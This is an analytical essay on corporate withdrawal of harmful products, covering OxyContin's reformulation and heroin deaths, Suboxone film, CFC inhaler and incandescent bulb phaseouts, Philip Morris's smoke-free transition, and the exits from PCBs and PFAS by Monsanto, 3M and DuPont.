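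In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) looked for the date from 2009 to 2011 at which each trend changed most clearly. They fitted one curve to the data before each possible date and another to the data after it. Oxycodone prescriptions broke from their trend in August 2010, the month the OxyContin tablet changed, and heroin deaths did so in September. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed a significant downward break at that time.

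To check whether something else that month could explain the rise, they also divided the states into four groups by their oxycodone supply and heroin deaths before 2010. Deaths rose fastest where many people used oxycodone and heroin was easy to find, as expected if the change was responsible. In those states the monthly heroin death rate had been 0.083 per 100,000. After the change it rose by an extra 0.0049 each month, enough on its own to double the rate in about a year and a half.

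Evans and colleagues attribute the quadrupling of the heroin death rate to the reformulation and conclude that each opioid death it prevented "was replaced with a heroin death". Their evidence for exact replacement is weaker than that phrase implies. They detected no change in the national trend for heroin and opioid deaths combined, but noise could have hidden a modest change. In three of the four groups of states, the combined rate grew more slowly after the reformulation. Alpert and colleagues likewise found no fall in total overdose deaths, but their margins of error were wide.

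Both teams expected that the new tablet might do more good later, as fewer people became addicted. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) followed the states to 2017 and found the opposite. A state with one standard deviation more exposure had 4.7 more overdose deaths of all kinds per 100,000 people in 2017. Nearly all of the increase involved fentanyl and similar synthetic opioids, which dealers had begun mixing into heroin and then cocaine. Powell and Pacula argue that the new tablet enlarged the illegal market just before these far deadlier drugs reached it.

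Some researchers disagree with the economists and blame the shift to illegal opioids on falling prescription opioid shipments rather than on OxyContin's reformulation. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, studied 9,419 opioid deaths in West Virginia. Most of the opioid tablets shipped there were generic oxycodone or hydrocodone, so people who misused OxyContin had other pills to turn to. Total shipments peaked in the third quarter of 2011, a year after the reformulation, and models that used this later date fitted the shift better than models that used the reformulation date. Lundstrom and colleagues also cite Zhang and Guth, who found that most OxyContin users switched to generic oxycodone.

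This is a reasonable challenge to the 80% figure, but West Virginia may be unusual. Many of its residents bought pills from lightly regulated pain clinics in Florida, and Florida's crackdown on those clinics did not take full effect until October 2011, which could have delayed the move to heroin. When Alpert and colleagues left out Florida, Kentucky and West Virginia, their estimate fell only slightly. It seems likely that the reformulation caused a large part of the early rise in heroin deaths, and that the shrinking supply of other pills added to it.

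In 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers to review the evidence, including four studies that Purdue had conducted at the agency's request. One found that injecting and snorting of OxyContin had fallen by up to 52% relative to other opioids, while another, based on insurance claims, found no effect on overdoses. The Hospitalist (2020) reported that the advisers voted 20 to 7 that the new tablet had reduced abuse by those routes. Only two thought it had reduced OxyContin abuse overall, and only one thought it had reduced overdoses. Citeline's *OxyContin Reformulation Reduced Abuse Via Non-Oral Routes But Not Overall Abuse* reported that FDA staff found it unclear whether the new tablet had brought a net benefit to public health.

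The studies do not prove that the FDA was wrong in 2013, because they estimate the effect of taking crushable tablets away from people who were already dependent on them. By 2013 the tablets were already gone, and the FDA had to decide whether to let several companies start selling them again. Cheap crushable copies might have drawn some people back from heroin, but they might also have introduced new people to opioids. The new tablet worked as its designers intended, and patients who swallowed it whole lost nothing. The harm came from heroin, which neither Purdue nor the FDA controlled.

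### Suboxone's move from tablet to film

Suboxone treats opioid addiction. It combines buprenorphine, which relieves craving and withdrawal, with naloxone, which discourages people from injecting it. Reckitt Benckiser's drug business, later spun off as Indivior, had the exclusive right to sell Suboxone tablets until October 2009. In August 2010 the FDA approved a film version, dissolved under the tongue, that patents would protect for many more years.

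The company then began moving patients to the film. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later alleged that the company had told doctors, without good evidence, that the film was safer because children were less likely to take it by accident. In September 2012, with generic tablets close to approval, Reckitt announced that it would withdraw its tablets, citing the danger to children. It also petitioned the FDA to refuse generic tablets that did not come in child-resistant, single-dose packaging.

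A single tablet can stop a small child's breathing. In an analysis that Reckitt commissioned of calls to poison centres, accidental exposures were roughly eight times as high for the tablets as for the film. But the tablets came loose in bottles and the film in individually sealed pouches, so the comparison supports safer packaging more than it supports the film. Reckitt could have sealed its tablets individually too, but it kept selling them in bottles for about six months after its announcement.

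In February 2013 the FDA rejected the petition and approved the first generic tablets. It found that Reckitt's evidence did not show the tablets were unsafe. It also wrote that the timing of the announcement, so close to the expected arrival of generics, "cannot be ignored", and referred the matter to the FTC.

Reckitt Benckiser agreed in 2019 to pay $1.4 billion to settle claims by the Justice Department, the FTC and the states over the marketing of Suboxone. The FTC's share was $50 million, and the company admitted no wrongdoing. In 2020 Indivior agreed to pay another $600 million, including $10 million to the FTC, and a subsidiary pleaded guilty to making false statements about health care. The subsidiary had given Massachusetts officials figures that wrongly suggested Suboxone film had the state's lowest rate of accidental exposure among children of any buprenorphine medicine. The state's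 insurance programme for poor people then extended its coverage of the film to households with children under six. Indivior's former chief executive, Shaun Thaxter, went to prison for six months.

The best defence of the switch is that accidents became rarer. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2016 that emergency visits by young children who had swallowed the drug fell as single-dose packaging spread. Young children probably benefited from the pouches, whatever the company's reasons for introducing them.

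Reckitt stopped selling the tablets for good, but generic makers began selling them, so the restraint did not last by the test used for the other cases. Reckitt still kept many patients on the film because it had more than two years to move them before generic tablets arrived. The FTC's settlements address that head start. If the companies introduce a new version of a drug in similar circumstances, they must keep the old one on sale for a limited time so that doctors and patients can choose. The rule makes sense for competition, but it would also delay a withdrawal made for genuine safety reasons.

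### Albuterol inhalers without CFCs

Albuterol, known as salbutamol outside the United States, opens the airways during an asthma attack. For decades most inhalers used CFCs to propel the drug, and the Montreal Protocol exempted these inhalers as an essential medical use. Drug companies developed replacements that used HFC-134a, a chemical also used in refrigerators. The medical industry calls it HFA. The FDA approved the first HFA albuterol inhaler in 1996.

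For the next ten years most American patients kept using CFC inhalers, because generic versions were cheap and worked well. An HFA maker would have gained little by withdrawing its CFC inhalers while other firms kept selling theirs. Some HFA makers, including Schering-Plough and Ivax, also sold generic CFC inhalers and continued to sell both types.

The inhaler makers had formed a lobby in 1989, the International Pharmaceutical Aerosol Consortium, which defended the medical exemption while its members worked on replacements. Once they had replacements to sell, it pressed governments to end the exemption, a reversal that Nick Baumann described in *Mother Jones* in 2011. Patient and medical groups also petitioned the FDA in 2003 to remove albuterol from the list of essential uses. In 2005 the FDA banned the sale of CFC albuterol inhalers after 31 December 2008. Its rules required at least two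 alternatives to be on the market in adequate supply, but none had to be generic.

Jena and colleagues measured the ban's effect on privately insured people with asthma in a 2015 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The average out-of-pocket cost per prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25.00 just after the ban, then fell to $21.00 by the end of 2010. For each $10 increase, the share of adults using albuterol fell by about one percentage point, and the share of children by about half a point. The researchers found no clear change in hospital admissions or emergency visits. The study covered only people with insurance, so it probably understates the effect on people who paid the full price. The FDA did not approve a generic HFA albuterol inhaler until 2020.

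The benefit to the ozone layer was small. American albuterol inhalers used roughly a thousand tonnes of CFCs a year, less than a tenth of the extra CFC-11 scientists later detected in the atmosphere after illegal production resumed. The FDA did not quantify the environmental benefit.

There were still good reasons to end the exemption. The United States had agreed to phase out CFCs and would have found it harder to hold other countries to the treaty if it kept asking for exemptions for products that had alternatives. Few plants still made CFCs pure enough for medicine, so supplies were becoming unreliable. HFC-134a also warms the climate much less than the CFCs it replaced. These arguments justify a phaseout at some point, but they are weaker as reasons to choose 2008, because waiting for generic HFA inhalers would have spared patients much of the cost at little risk to the ozone layer. But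 generic makers would have had less reason to develop HFA inhalers while cheap CFC ones were still on sale.

### The regulator's part in keeping rivals out

The makers of OxyContin and Suboxone each withdrew a product and cited safety, but the FDA accepted the argument only from Purdue, OxyContin's maker. Crushable OxyContin disappeared from the legal market, while Suboxone tablets remained on sale from other companies. Owning the substitute gave both firms a reason to stop selling the original, but the FDA determined whether anyone else could sell it. With inhalers, a ban on the original and patents on the replacements together kept cheap competition away for more than a decade.

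These companies had no reason to reverse their decisions, so this kind of restraint can be very stable, but its stability is poor evidence that it improves safety. The new OxyContin tablet remained the only version on the market while deaths from heroin and fentanyl rose. Purdue would have had the same commercial reason to keep the original off sale whether the change reduced deaths or increased them.

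Regulators can decide whether a company's old product should return without knowing the company's motive. A selfish company can be right about a danger, as Reckitt was about the risk of loose tablets to small children. Motive matters more when regulators judge the evidence, because the company that wants the ruling often supplies much of the data. The FDA checked Purdue's claims against laboratory tests and rejected Reckitt's inference from poison-centre calls. Massachusetts accepted Indivior's figures and changed its coverage as a result.

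## Cigarettes and light bulbs: firms that sold both products

Purdue and Reckitt knew roughly when their old medicines would stop earning much, because their exclusive rights were running out. Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro almost everywhere outside the United States, has no such deadline, because a cigarette brand does not expire. It also owns a substitute with a higher margin than cigarettes. If owning the substitute were enough to make a firm stop selling the original, the company should be phasing out cigarettes.

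In 1954 a Philip Morris vice-president said that if the company had any thought that it was harming its customers, "we would stop business tomorrow", as critics recalled in a Fortune commentary (2018). DuPont made the same kind of promise about CFCs twenty years later, and in both cases the company itself would judge the evidence.

### Philip Morris International's smoke-free plan

In 2016 Philip Morris International announced that it wanted to replace cigarettes with products that deliver nicotine without burning tobacco. The most important is IQOS, a device that heats a stick of tobacco. The company also sells ZYN nicotine pouches and VEEV e-cigarettes. It says it has spent more than $16 billion on smoke-free products since 2008.

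Smoke-free products brought in 2.7% of Philip Morris International's revenue in 2016 and 41.5% in 2025, according to *Smoke-Free Transition*, a website that compiles the company's published figures. They brought in more than half of its revenue in 27 countries and territories, according to the company's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). That is a large change for a company of this size, but slower than planned, since it had aimed to get more than half of its total revenue from smoke-free products by 2025. It now aims to be "substantially smoke-free" by 2030, meaning more than two-thirds of revenue, an ambition that Iscte Executive Education dates to 2023. *Smoke-Free Transition* projects that the share will not pass 50% until about 2032.

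The company has done worse on cigarettes. In 2020 it set an "aspirational" target of shipping no more than 550 billion a year by 2025. A University of Bath study led by John Mehegan found that the company would have met this target if its existing trend had continued. Shipments had been falling by about 30 billion a year before the announcement, but afterwards they fell by only 3 or 4 billion a year. The researchers predicted that the company would overshoot its target by more than 10%. It shipped 607 billion cigarettes in 2025, 10.4% over the target but still a fifth fewer than in 2017.

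Philip Morris's shift to smoke-free revenue stalled in 2026. Insider Monkey's *Philip Morris (PM) Passed 40% Smoke-Free Revenue, but Cigarettes Did the Growing* reports that in the third quarter sales of cigarettes and other burned tobacco grew by 6.4%, while smoke-free sales grew by 4.1%. The smoke-free share of revenue was 41% a year earlier, according to Tobacco Reporter's *PMI Reports Strong Q3 Based on Smoke-Free Surge* (2025), so those growth rates would lower it to about 40.5%.

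Poor margins on the substitute cannot explain this. In the first half of 2026, smoke-free products sold outside the United States had a gross margin of 70%, against 67.7% for burned tobacco, according to Benzinga's transcript, *Philip Morris Intl Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). An IQOS stick also sells for more than a cigarette. (Gross margin leaves out marketing and research, which probably cost more for the newer products.) The company therefore has good reason to encourage smokers to switch.

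But Philip Morris International also profits from the smokers who do not switch. Its smoke-free revenue in 2025 was $16.9 billion, according to Tobacco Reporter's *PMI Releases Value Report 2025, Sets Value Plan 2030+*, which leaves about $24 billion from everything else. At a margin of 67.7%, that is roughly $16 billion of gross profit in one year, about as much as the company has spent on smoke-free products since 2008. The firm in the invented example had to choose between selling the original and withdrawing it in favour of the substitute. Philip Morris International can sell both, and withdrawing cigarettes would be profitable only if nearly all of its smokers moved to its own substitutes.

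The company calls the overlap temporary. Emmanuel Babeau, then its finance chief, described competing in cigarettes while trying to transform the market as "not a contradiction but a necessary phase in our journey" (Tobacco Reporter's *PMI Outlines Smoke-Free Progress in Annual Report*). The journalist Marc Gunther writes in *Can Big Tobacco redeem itself?* that Marlboro generates the cash for the new products. Still, the company does not seem to be winding cigarettes down. In the first half of 2026 it raised prices for burned tobacco products 9.2%, and its gross profit from those products rose 6.1%. Octel likewise raised its prices as demand for its lead additive fell.

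### The argument that rivals would take over

Campaigners asked Philip Morris International in 2017 why it did not stop selling cigarettes. The company replied that it had about 15% of the world market, or some 150 million smokers, and that if its brands disappeared, competitors, "both the lawful and the illicit ones", would quickly supply those smokers (Philip Morris International, 2017). Gunther adds that selling the cigarette business would not help either, because any buyer would keep selling cigarettes. The same thing happened when GM sold its share of Ethyl, and the business carried on.

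This is probably right as a prediction about one company's sudden exit, because nicotine is addictive and other brands are on the same shelf. Such an exit would fail the test of lasting restraint, since rivals would take over the sales.

However, the argument shows only that quitting the cigarette market alone is futile. If rivals are the obstacle, the company should want a rule that binds them too, but its position on such rules is mixed. Its website opposes abrupt bans, citing Bhutan and South Africa, where it says bans led to illicit supply. It prefers to phase cigarettes out while smokers have alternatives. In 2021 its chief executive, Jacek Olczak, said the British government should treat cigarettes like petrol cars, which the government then planned to ban from 2030. A ban a decade away would eventually remove competitors' cigarettes, and the company could keep earning from both products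 until then.

Critics reply that the company could do much to reduce smoking without losing smokers to rivals. For instance, it could stop promoting cigarettes, but the campaign group STOP says it has continued to spend billions on marketing them. In July 2026 Babeau told investors that Marlboro's international market share had matched its record high of 11%. If rivals would have sold those cigarettes anyway, Marlboro's record share may have done little extra harm. But it is hard to reconcile with a plan that Philip Morris International describes as "working to make cigarettes obsolete".

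*PMI's 2025 results for cigarette shipments debunk 'smoke-free world' rhetoric* (2026) judges Philip Morris International by a standard close to the company's own. In 2018, a foundation that the company had set up launched an index of how far tobacco firms were transforming, and one of its core measures was whether they were phasing out smoked tobacco.

Philip Morris International could also test its prediction at modest cost. The company says smoke-free products brought in over 75% of its revenue in six markets in 2024. It could withdraw its cigarettes from one of those markets where it still sells them, and see how many customers moved to IQOS and how many to a rival's cigarettes.

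Some evidence supports the company. Its cigarette shipments rose 1.1% in the second quarter of 2026, and it attributed the stronger demand mainly to large markets where smoke-free products are banned or barely sold. The whole industry's cigarette sales were falling where smoke-free products are well established. In Japan, heated tobacco now makes up more than half of all nicotine sales. This suggests that the substitute replaces cigarettes for many people, and that governments that ban it may be prolonging smoking. It also shows that the company will sell more cigarettes where it cannot sell the substitute.

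### How much safer the products are

Burning tobacco creates most of the toxic substances in smoke, so heating it instead should expose people to less of them. A 2022 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found with moderate certainty that people who switched to heated tobacco had lower exposure to harmful chemicals than people who kept smoking. Tobacco companies funded all the trials that measured this. The trials were too short to show whether fewer people fell ill, and none tested whether heated tobacco helps people stop smoking.

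The FDA made a similar distinction in 2020, when it let the company advertise that switching completely to IQOS reduces exposure to harmful chemicals but refused to allow the claim that switching reduces the risk of disease. The agency has since gone further for ZYN, which contains no tobacco leaf, by letting the company say that using it instead of cigarettes lowers the risk of lung cancer, heart disease and four other conditions.

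The critics writing in Fortune point to "light" cigarettes, which tobacco companies sold as safer although they were not. That is a fair warning about company-funded science, but light cigarettes still burned tobacco, which heated tobacco products are designed not to do. Heated tobacco is probably less harmful than smoking for someone who switches completely, though nobody can yet say by how much, and it is more harmful than using no nicotine. The size of the benefit does not affect whether the company showed restraint, because it was still selling 607 billion ordinary cigarettes a year.

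### Light bulbs and the rule the makers asked for

An incandescent bulb makes light by heating a metal filament until it glows, and wastes most of the electricity as heat. On 7 December 2006 Philips, the Dutch company that was then the world's largest bulb maker, called in Brussels for a faster switch to efficient lighting (Philips 2009). In March 2007 it joined the NRDC and other groups in Washington in seeking an end to inefficient incandescents in the United States by 2016 (NRDC, *New Plan Brightens Future for Clean, Efficient Lighting*, 2007). The coalition estimated that this could save enough energy to replace 80 planned coal-fired power plants (The Christian Science Monitor, *Big lighting firm leads move to phase out incandescent bulb*). In 2009 Philips welcomed the European Union's decision to phase out incandescents by 2012 (Philips 2009).

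Philips's lighting business, now called Signify, describes this as a gamble. In the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *Signify*, the company says that incandescents made up two-thirds of its sales volume in 2006 and that LEDs, which produce light from a semiconductor, were not ready for general use. But Philips already sold compact fluorescent lamps, which use about a quarter of the electricity. In its 2007 announcement, reproduced by LED professional (2010), Philips called for wider use of "existing" efficient products. Incandescents were a commodity that often sold for under 50 cents, and Philips could expect higher margins on both replacements. So Philips owned a substitute, and like Philip Morris International, it used income from the old product to develop the next one.

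GE tried to save the incandescent bulb. Three weeks before the Washington announcement, GE (2007) promised a version by 2010 that might eventually match compact fluorescents. Like Ethyl's "lead tolerant" converter, it was a way to meet a coming standard while still selling the main product. GE dropped the project in 2008.

Congress passed efficiency limits in December 2007 with the support of the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA), whose members included the large bulb makers. The limits were milder than they sounded, because halogen bulbs, an improved incandescent from the same manufacturers, could meet them. Halogens gave about 17 lumens (a measure of light) per watt, compared with about 13 for an ordinary 60-watt bulb. Congress also exempted many special shapes and types. It added a second stage that would require at least 45 lumens per watt, more than any halogen bulb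 could give, from January 2020 if the Energy Department had not completed a suitable rule of its own.

| Date | Decision | Bulbs affected |
|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | Congress sets limits that take effect from 2012 to 2014 | Ordinary pear-shaped bulbs, from 100 watts down to 40 |
| January 2017 | The Energy Department extends the second stage to more types from January 2020 | Reflector, candle-shaped, globe and three-way bulbs, among others |
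| September 2019 | The department withdraws that extension | The same added types |
| December 2019 | The department declines to tighten the limits | Ordinary halogen bulbs |
| May 2022 | The department restores the wider definition and applies the 45-lumen minimum | Both groups |
| August 2023 | Full enforcement begins, including against shops | Both groups |

NEMA opposed the 2017 extension, sued over it, and supported the Trump administration's rollback two years later. When California applied the wider definition on its own authority, NEMA sued the state too, but a federal judge refused to block the rule. Environmental groups counted about 2.7 billion American sockets that used the added bulb types, nearly half of the total.

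NEMA argued that the department had exceeded its authority, because Congress had deliberately exempted these bulbs and had made any end to the exemptions depend partly on sales data. It also argued that banning sales from a single date would leave companies with stock they could not sell, and that the rule was unnecessary because buyers were moving to LEDs anyway.

The legal objection was serious enough that the department adopted a version of it in 2019. The point about LEDs was also largely true. An efficient bulb saves its buyer money, whereas a CFC substitute mainly protected other people, so LEDs could win many customers without a ban. But if LEDs were about to take the whole market, the rule would have cost the manufacturers little except some unsold stock, and a longer transition could have solved that problem. Their opposition makes more sense if they expected to keep selling halogen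 and decorative incandescents profitably for years.

LEDs had also become less attractive to own. Signify says the market became much more competitive once making bulbs no longer required glassworks, which had kept small firms out. LEDs also need replacing far less often. At three hours a day, a 1,000-hour incandescent burns out in about 11 months, while a 15,000-hour LED lasts nearly 14 years. To earn as much from a socket, the manufacturer has to make as much profit on one LED as it used to make on 15 incandescents. A company in that position would welcome a rule that removed 50-cent bulbs in 2007, when it could sell more expensive ones, and resist a rule that removed its last repeat customers in 2020.

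NEMA may not have spoken for every member, and Signify may have been less attached to halogens than others were. Even so, the industry's support in 2007 was a poor guide to what it would accept ten years later. It backed the rule for bulbs it was ready to replace but opposed it for bulbs that were still profitable, much as Chemours backed limits on HFCs while resisting restrictions on its HFOs. Congress had allowed for some delay by writing the minimum of 45 lumens per watt into the statute, and the Biden administration relied on it in 2022. By the time the department fully enforced the minimum, the manufacturers had gained more than three and a half years of sales.

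## PCBs, PFOS and PFOA: exits driven by liability

Philip Morris International and the bulb makers owned substitutes but kept selling their older products. Monsanto and 3M are a better test of whether a firm can stop without a substitute. Both stopped making chemicals that had spread through the environment, although they had replacements for only some uses. Both also had good reason to expect lawsuits.

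### Monsanto and PCBs

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) are oily compounds that resist fire and insulate well. Electrical manufacturers filled transformers and capacitors with them, and other firms put them in hydraulic fluid, paint, sealants and carbonless copy paper. Monsanto, an American chemical company, had sold PCBs under the name Aroclor since 1930. In the late 1960s scientists began finding PCBs in fish and birds.

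Monsanto set up a committee to respond. Its first listed aim was to permit "continued sales and profits", according to the *Minutes of Aroclor "Ad Hoc" Committee* (1969). The *PCB Presentation to Corporate Development Committee* sets out four options that managers put to senior executives that November. Monsanto earned a gross profit of $10 million a year on PCB sales of $22 million.

The managers thought doing nothing was the quickest way to be forced out of business. Leaving PCBs altogether would mean writing off $7 million to $8.8 million, and there was "selfishly too much Monsanto profit to go out". Another option was to drop only Aroclor 1254 and 1260, the heavily chlorinated grades that caused most of the concern. The managers instead recommended treating each market separately. If the concern stayed confined to those two grades, they gave themselves a 70% chance of keeping or converting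 $20.3 million of the $22 million in sales.

Monsanto's plans for each market depended on whether the PCBs could escape and on what customers could use instead.

| Use | What could replace PCBs | Monsanto's plan in 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic fluids | Other fluids, including Monsanto's own | Reformulate by early 1971 |
| Coatings and sealants | Substitutes in development | Replace or stop selling by the end of 1970 |
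| Carbonless copy paper | Substitutes in testing | Replace by July 1971 |
| Transformers | Air, oil or gas, at a cost in safety, size or noise | Keep selling |
| Capacitors | Nothing immediately | Keep selling |

Monsanto's executives had initially decided to plan a phaseout of Aroclor 1254 and 1260. General Electric, a large customer, objected that the resulting fires and explosions would be worse than the pollution. It offered to have an officer say publicly that losing the two grades would cause serious blackouts. Monsanto then changed its plan, and by May 1970 management was proposing to sell persistent PCBs only for sealed equipment, according to a Monsanto memo.

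The uses Monsanto scheduled for replacement or closure brought in $6.1 million a year, or 28% of its PCB sales. It hoped to sell its own substitutes for most of them. It was prepared to abandon coatings and sealants without a substitute of its own, but these were worth only $2 million. This is slight evidence against the claim that lasting restraint requires owning the substitute. But Monsanto kept selling PCBs to electrical customers who had no good alternative, which supports the claim.

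Monsanto stopped making PCBs in 1977, the year after Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which banned their manufacture. EcoWatch's *Poison Papers* reports that a Monsanto vice-president later said the company had stopped voluntarily. "Voluntary" describes Monsanto's early restrictions better than its final exit, because by 1977 a ban was certain.

Other companies also made PCBs, including Bayer in West Germany, Prodelec in France, Caffaro in Italy, Kanegafuchi in Japan and several producers in Eastern Europe. In 1970 Monsanto contacted the western European producers and found them indifferent at first. Bayer and Prodelec became more concerned, but Caffaro did not believe it had a problem. Japan ended production in the early 1970s, while European manufacturers continued into the 1980s and Russian ones into the early 1990s.

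### 3M leaves PFOS

3M made PFOS and PFOA, two chemicals from the PFAS family with chains of eight carbon atoms. PFOS chemistry went into Scotchgard stain repellents, grease-resistant food packaging and firefighting foam, and 3M sold PFOA to other manufacturers.

On 16 May 2000 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS and PFOA. According to 3M's (2000) press release to employees, the affected products brought in about 2% of its nearly $16 billion in annual sales, and 1,500 of its 71,000 staff worked on them. CFCs had been a similarly small part of DuPont's business. 3M expected a one-time charge of about $200 million, or roughly seven months of sales from the products it was giving up. Its shares rose almost 5% that day, going by the prices in edie's *Phase-out of POP-like chemical turns spotlight on fluorocarbons*, so investors were evidently not alarmed.

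3M told the public that its products were safe and that the traces of these chemicals in people posed no health risk. The EPA was more worried. Its email to regulators abroad, *Phaseout of PFOS* (Auer, 2000), summarised the evidence, much of which 3M had supplied. Blood samples from the general population contained PFOS, and the body takes about four years to get rid of half of it. In one study, rats exposed to PFOS had young that died soon after birth, and at a lower dose many of the next generation died. Researchers also found PFOS in undosed laboratory rats and traced it to fish meal in their food.

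3M made its decision after negotiating with the EPA. Accounts differ on whether the agency forced it, but the threat of regulation was less immediate than the one DuPont faced over CFCs in 1986. Auer wrote that regulating PFOS would have been "difficult and time consuming at best". The PFAS Project, which tracks contaminated sites, lists lawsuits among the pressures on 3M, although the company's largest settlements came more than twenty years later. It is unclear how much weight 3M gave to liability in 2000, but with evidence like this accumulating in its own files, it could expect continued production to become more expensive.

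3M did not have a replacement ready for most customers. Carpet mills got one right away, but the interim consumer spray repelled water and not grease. FloorDaily's *3M Looks To Get Scotchgard Back On Track* reports that Scotchgard lost two-thirds of its $300 million in annual sales. 3M took about three years to relaunch the main products with PFBS, a related chemical with four carbon atoms, and still had nothing for upholstery makers. 3M said more than 40 studies supported the new formula's safety, but it kept them confidential.

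3M's exit from PFOS is stronger evidence against the necessity claim. 3M gave up PFOS before it had a good substitute and lost most of an established business for several years, though it may have expected to win those customers back, as DuPont did when it gave up CFCs.

The exit also lasted in the United States. 3M had been the only American maker of PFOS, and the EPA then required companies to undergo a review before making or importing the phased-out chemicals. In 2012 no company reported making or importing more than 25,000 pounds of PFOS, according to ITRC's *PFAS Reductions and Alternative PFAS Formulations*.

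### DuPont starts making PFOA

PFOA turned out differently. DuPont had bought it from 3M since 1951 to help make Teflon, the non-stick coating. When 3M stopped supplying it, DuPont built its own production line at Fayetteville, North Carolina, and began making PFOA in the autumn of 2002. According to the PFAS Project, DuPont told state officials three months after production began that PFOA was in the groundwater under the plant, but the public did not find out until 2005.

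DuPont says that it had to keep supplying customers with critical applications, that no replacement existed, and that it believed at the time it could make PFOA safely. Its position differed from 3M's, because 3M was giving up a chemical it sold to others, while DuPont would have put its Teflon business at risk. But DuPont had more warning of the legal danger than most companies. In 2001 it had settled with the Tennants, a West Virginia farming family who blamed its waste for killing their cattle.

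3M's exit from PFOA therefore does not count as lasting restraint. Its biggest effect on DuPont's Teflon business was to change where the PFOA came from.

### The Stewardship Program and GenX

In the early 2000s the EPA relied partly on what it described as non-enforceable agreements with 3M and DuPont to monitor PFOA around their plants. In 2006 it invited eight companies to join the PFOA Stewardship Program, which was also voluntary. The companies, including 3M and DuPont, agreed to cut PFOA emissions and the amount of PFOA in their products by 95% by 2010, and to work towards eliminating both by 2015. They reported meeting the targets.

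The programme partly solved the problem that had undermined 3M's exit. The main producers and users would leave together, so none had to fear losing customers to another member, but the programme did not bind companies outside it. DuPont joined after settling with people who had drunk contaminated water near its West Virginia plant and paying the EPA $16.5 million for failing to report what it knew. By then DuPont was also looking for a replacement, so its eventual exit from PFOA is weak evidence that liability alone is enough.

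The members mostly moved to other PFAS, often with shorter carbon chains. DuPont replaced PFOA with a chemical it called GenX, which was supposed to persist less. In 2016 The Intercept reported that GenX had caused cancer in laboratory animals. The shorter-chain chemicals are less likely to build up in the body, but some scientists think they may be more toxic.

In 2024 the EPA limited GenX in drinking water to 10 parts per trillion and PFOA to 4. In May 2026 it proposed to rescind the GenX limit and give water suppliers until 2031 to meet the PFOA limit (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *PFAS in Drinking Water*). Neither proposal was final by 21 November (Jones, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, 2026). Chemours, which also took over this part of DuPont's business, agreed in June to pay $450 million for years of illegal PFAS discharges (Associated Press,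 *US says chemical maker Chemours to pay $450M to settle 'forever chemicals'*, 2026).

GenX looks like a regrettable substitution, though switching to it was perhaps less harmful than staying with PFOA. Liability for PFOA gave DuPont a reason to stop using it, but a weaker reason to abandon the whole chemical family, because nobody could yet sue over harm from a replacement that had barely been studied.

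### Whether polluting paid for DuPont

In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026), Shapira and Zingales used DuPont's internal documents to estimate what PFOA was worth to the company. They focused on a May 1984 meeting at headquarters. DuPont already knew that PFOA was toxic and accumulated in human blood, and it had just found the chemical in tap water near its West Virginia plant. The executives could stop using PFOA, install equipment to burn the waste, or continue as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping, but the executives decided to continue as before, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

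Shapira and Zingales converted every gain and cost into its value in 1984. A dollar in 1984 was worth more than a dollar due later, because the company could invest it in the meantime.

| Quantity | Value in 1984 | How they estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from using PFOA | $1.1 billion | $100–200 million a year until 2013, growing with inflation, discounted at 17.1% a year |
| Cost of burning the waste | $19 million | $1 million to build an incinerator and $1 million a year to run it |
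| Legal penalties | $100 million | Main fines and settlements from 1997 to 2017, discounted at 9.8% a year |
| Harm to neighbours' health | $369 million | Extra cases of six diseases among 70,000 people, counting treatment and deaths |

Burning the waste was best for society, because it would have avoided much of the $369 million in harm for $19 million. An incinerator would have benefited DuPont by lowering its risk of paying the penalties. Spending $19 million to avoid a $100 million penalty is worthwhile only if the chance of having to pay it is above 19%.

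Shapira and Zingales think DuPont's executives would have put the chance lower than that. They point to four unlikely events that led to the large settlements. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the farmers' case. DuPont's own lawyers wrote candid emails without realising that opponents could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun allowing people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The residents' lawyers used settlement money to pay for blood tests and interviews, which produced a health study of about 65,000 people. If each event had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all four would be about 6%.

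That multiplication probably understates the risk, since it gives the odds of only one route to liability. Another lawyer or a government scientist might have exposed the pollution. The 19% threshold also leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation. And the documents do not prove that the executives reasoned this way. The memo on the meeting recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard, although it omitted important evidence.

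Even if DuPont had been certain of paying the penalties, stopping altogether would have meant giving up $1.1 billion in profit to avoid a cost of $100 million. At best, the liability it eventually faced could have given it reason to buy an incinerator. For DuPont to give up PFOA without a substitute, the penalties would have had to be about eleven times as large or come much sooner.

Most of the gap is due to delay. Shapira and Zingales count payments by DuPont that total roughly $1.14 billion in nominal dollars. If DuPont had owed that sum in 1984, it would have cancelled the entire profit. The largest payment, $670 million in 2017, had a present value of only about $31 million when the executives met.

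DuPont also contributed to the delay. The Toxic Substances Control Act let chemicals already in use stay on the market unless the EPA had evidence of substantial risk, and companies held most of the evidence. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study PFOA's effects on people, but executives decided to wait until "after we are sued". The threat of a large penalty can discourage the research that would make a lawsuit possible. Raising the penalty alone might make this worse, so Shapira and Zingales also propose ways to reveal information earlier, such as rewarding employees who report pollution.

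### 3M leaves PFAS altogether

3M said in December 2022 that it would stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025. It met that deadline, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *3M ends PFAS manufacturing on schedule* (2026). The company had recently been selling more than $1.2 billion a year of products containing PFAS, and the exit eliminated 1,200 jobs. 3M still uses PFAS made by other companies in parts such as batteries, circuit boards and seals. 3M's *PFAS and their uses* adds that the company is still selling some products made before the deadline while customers switch.

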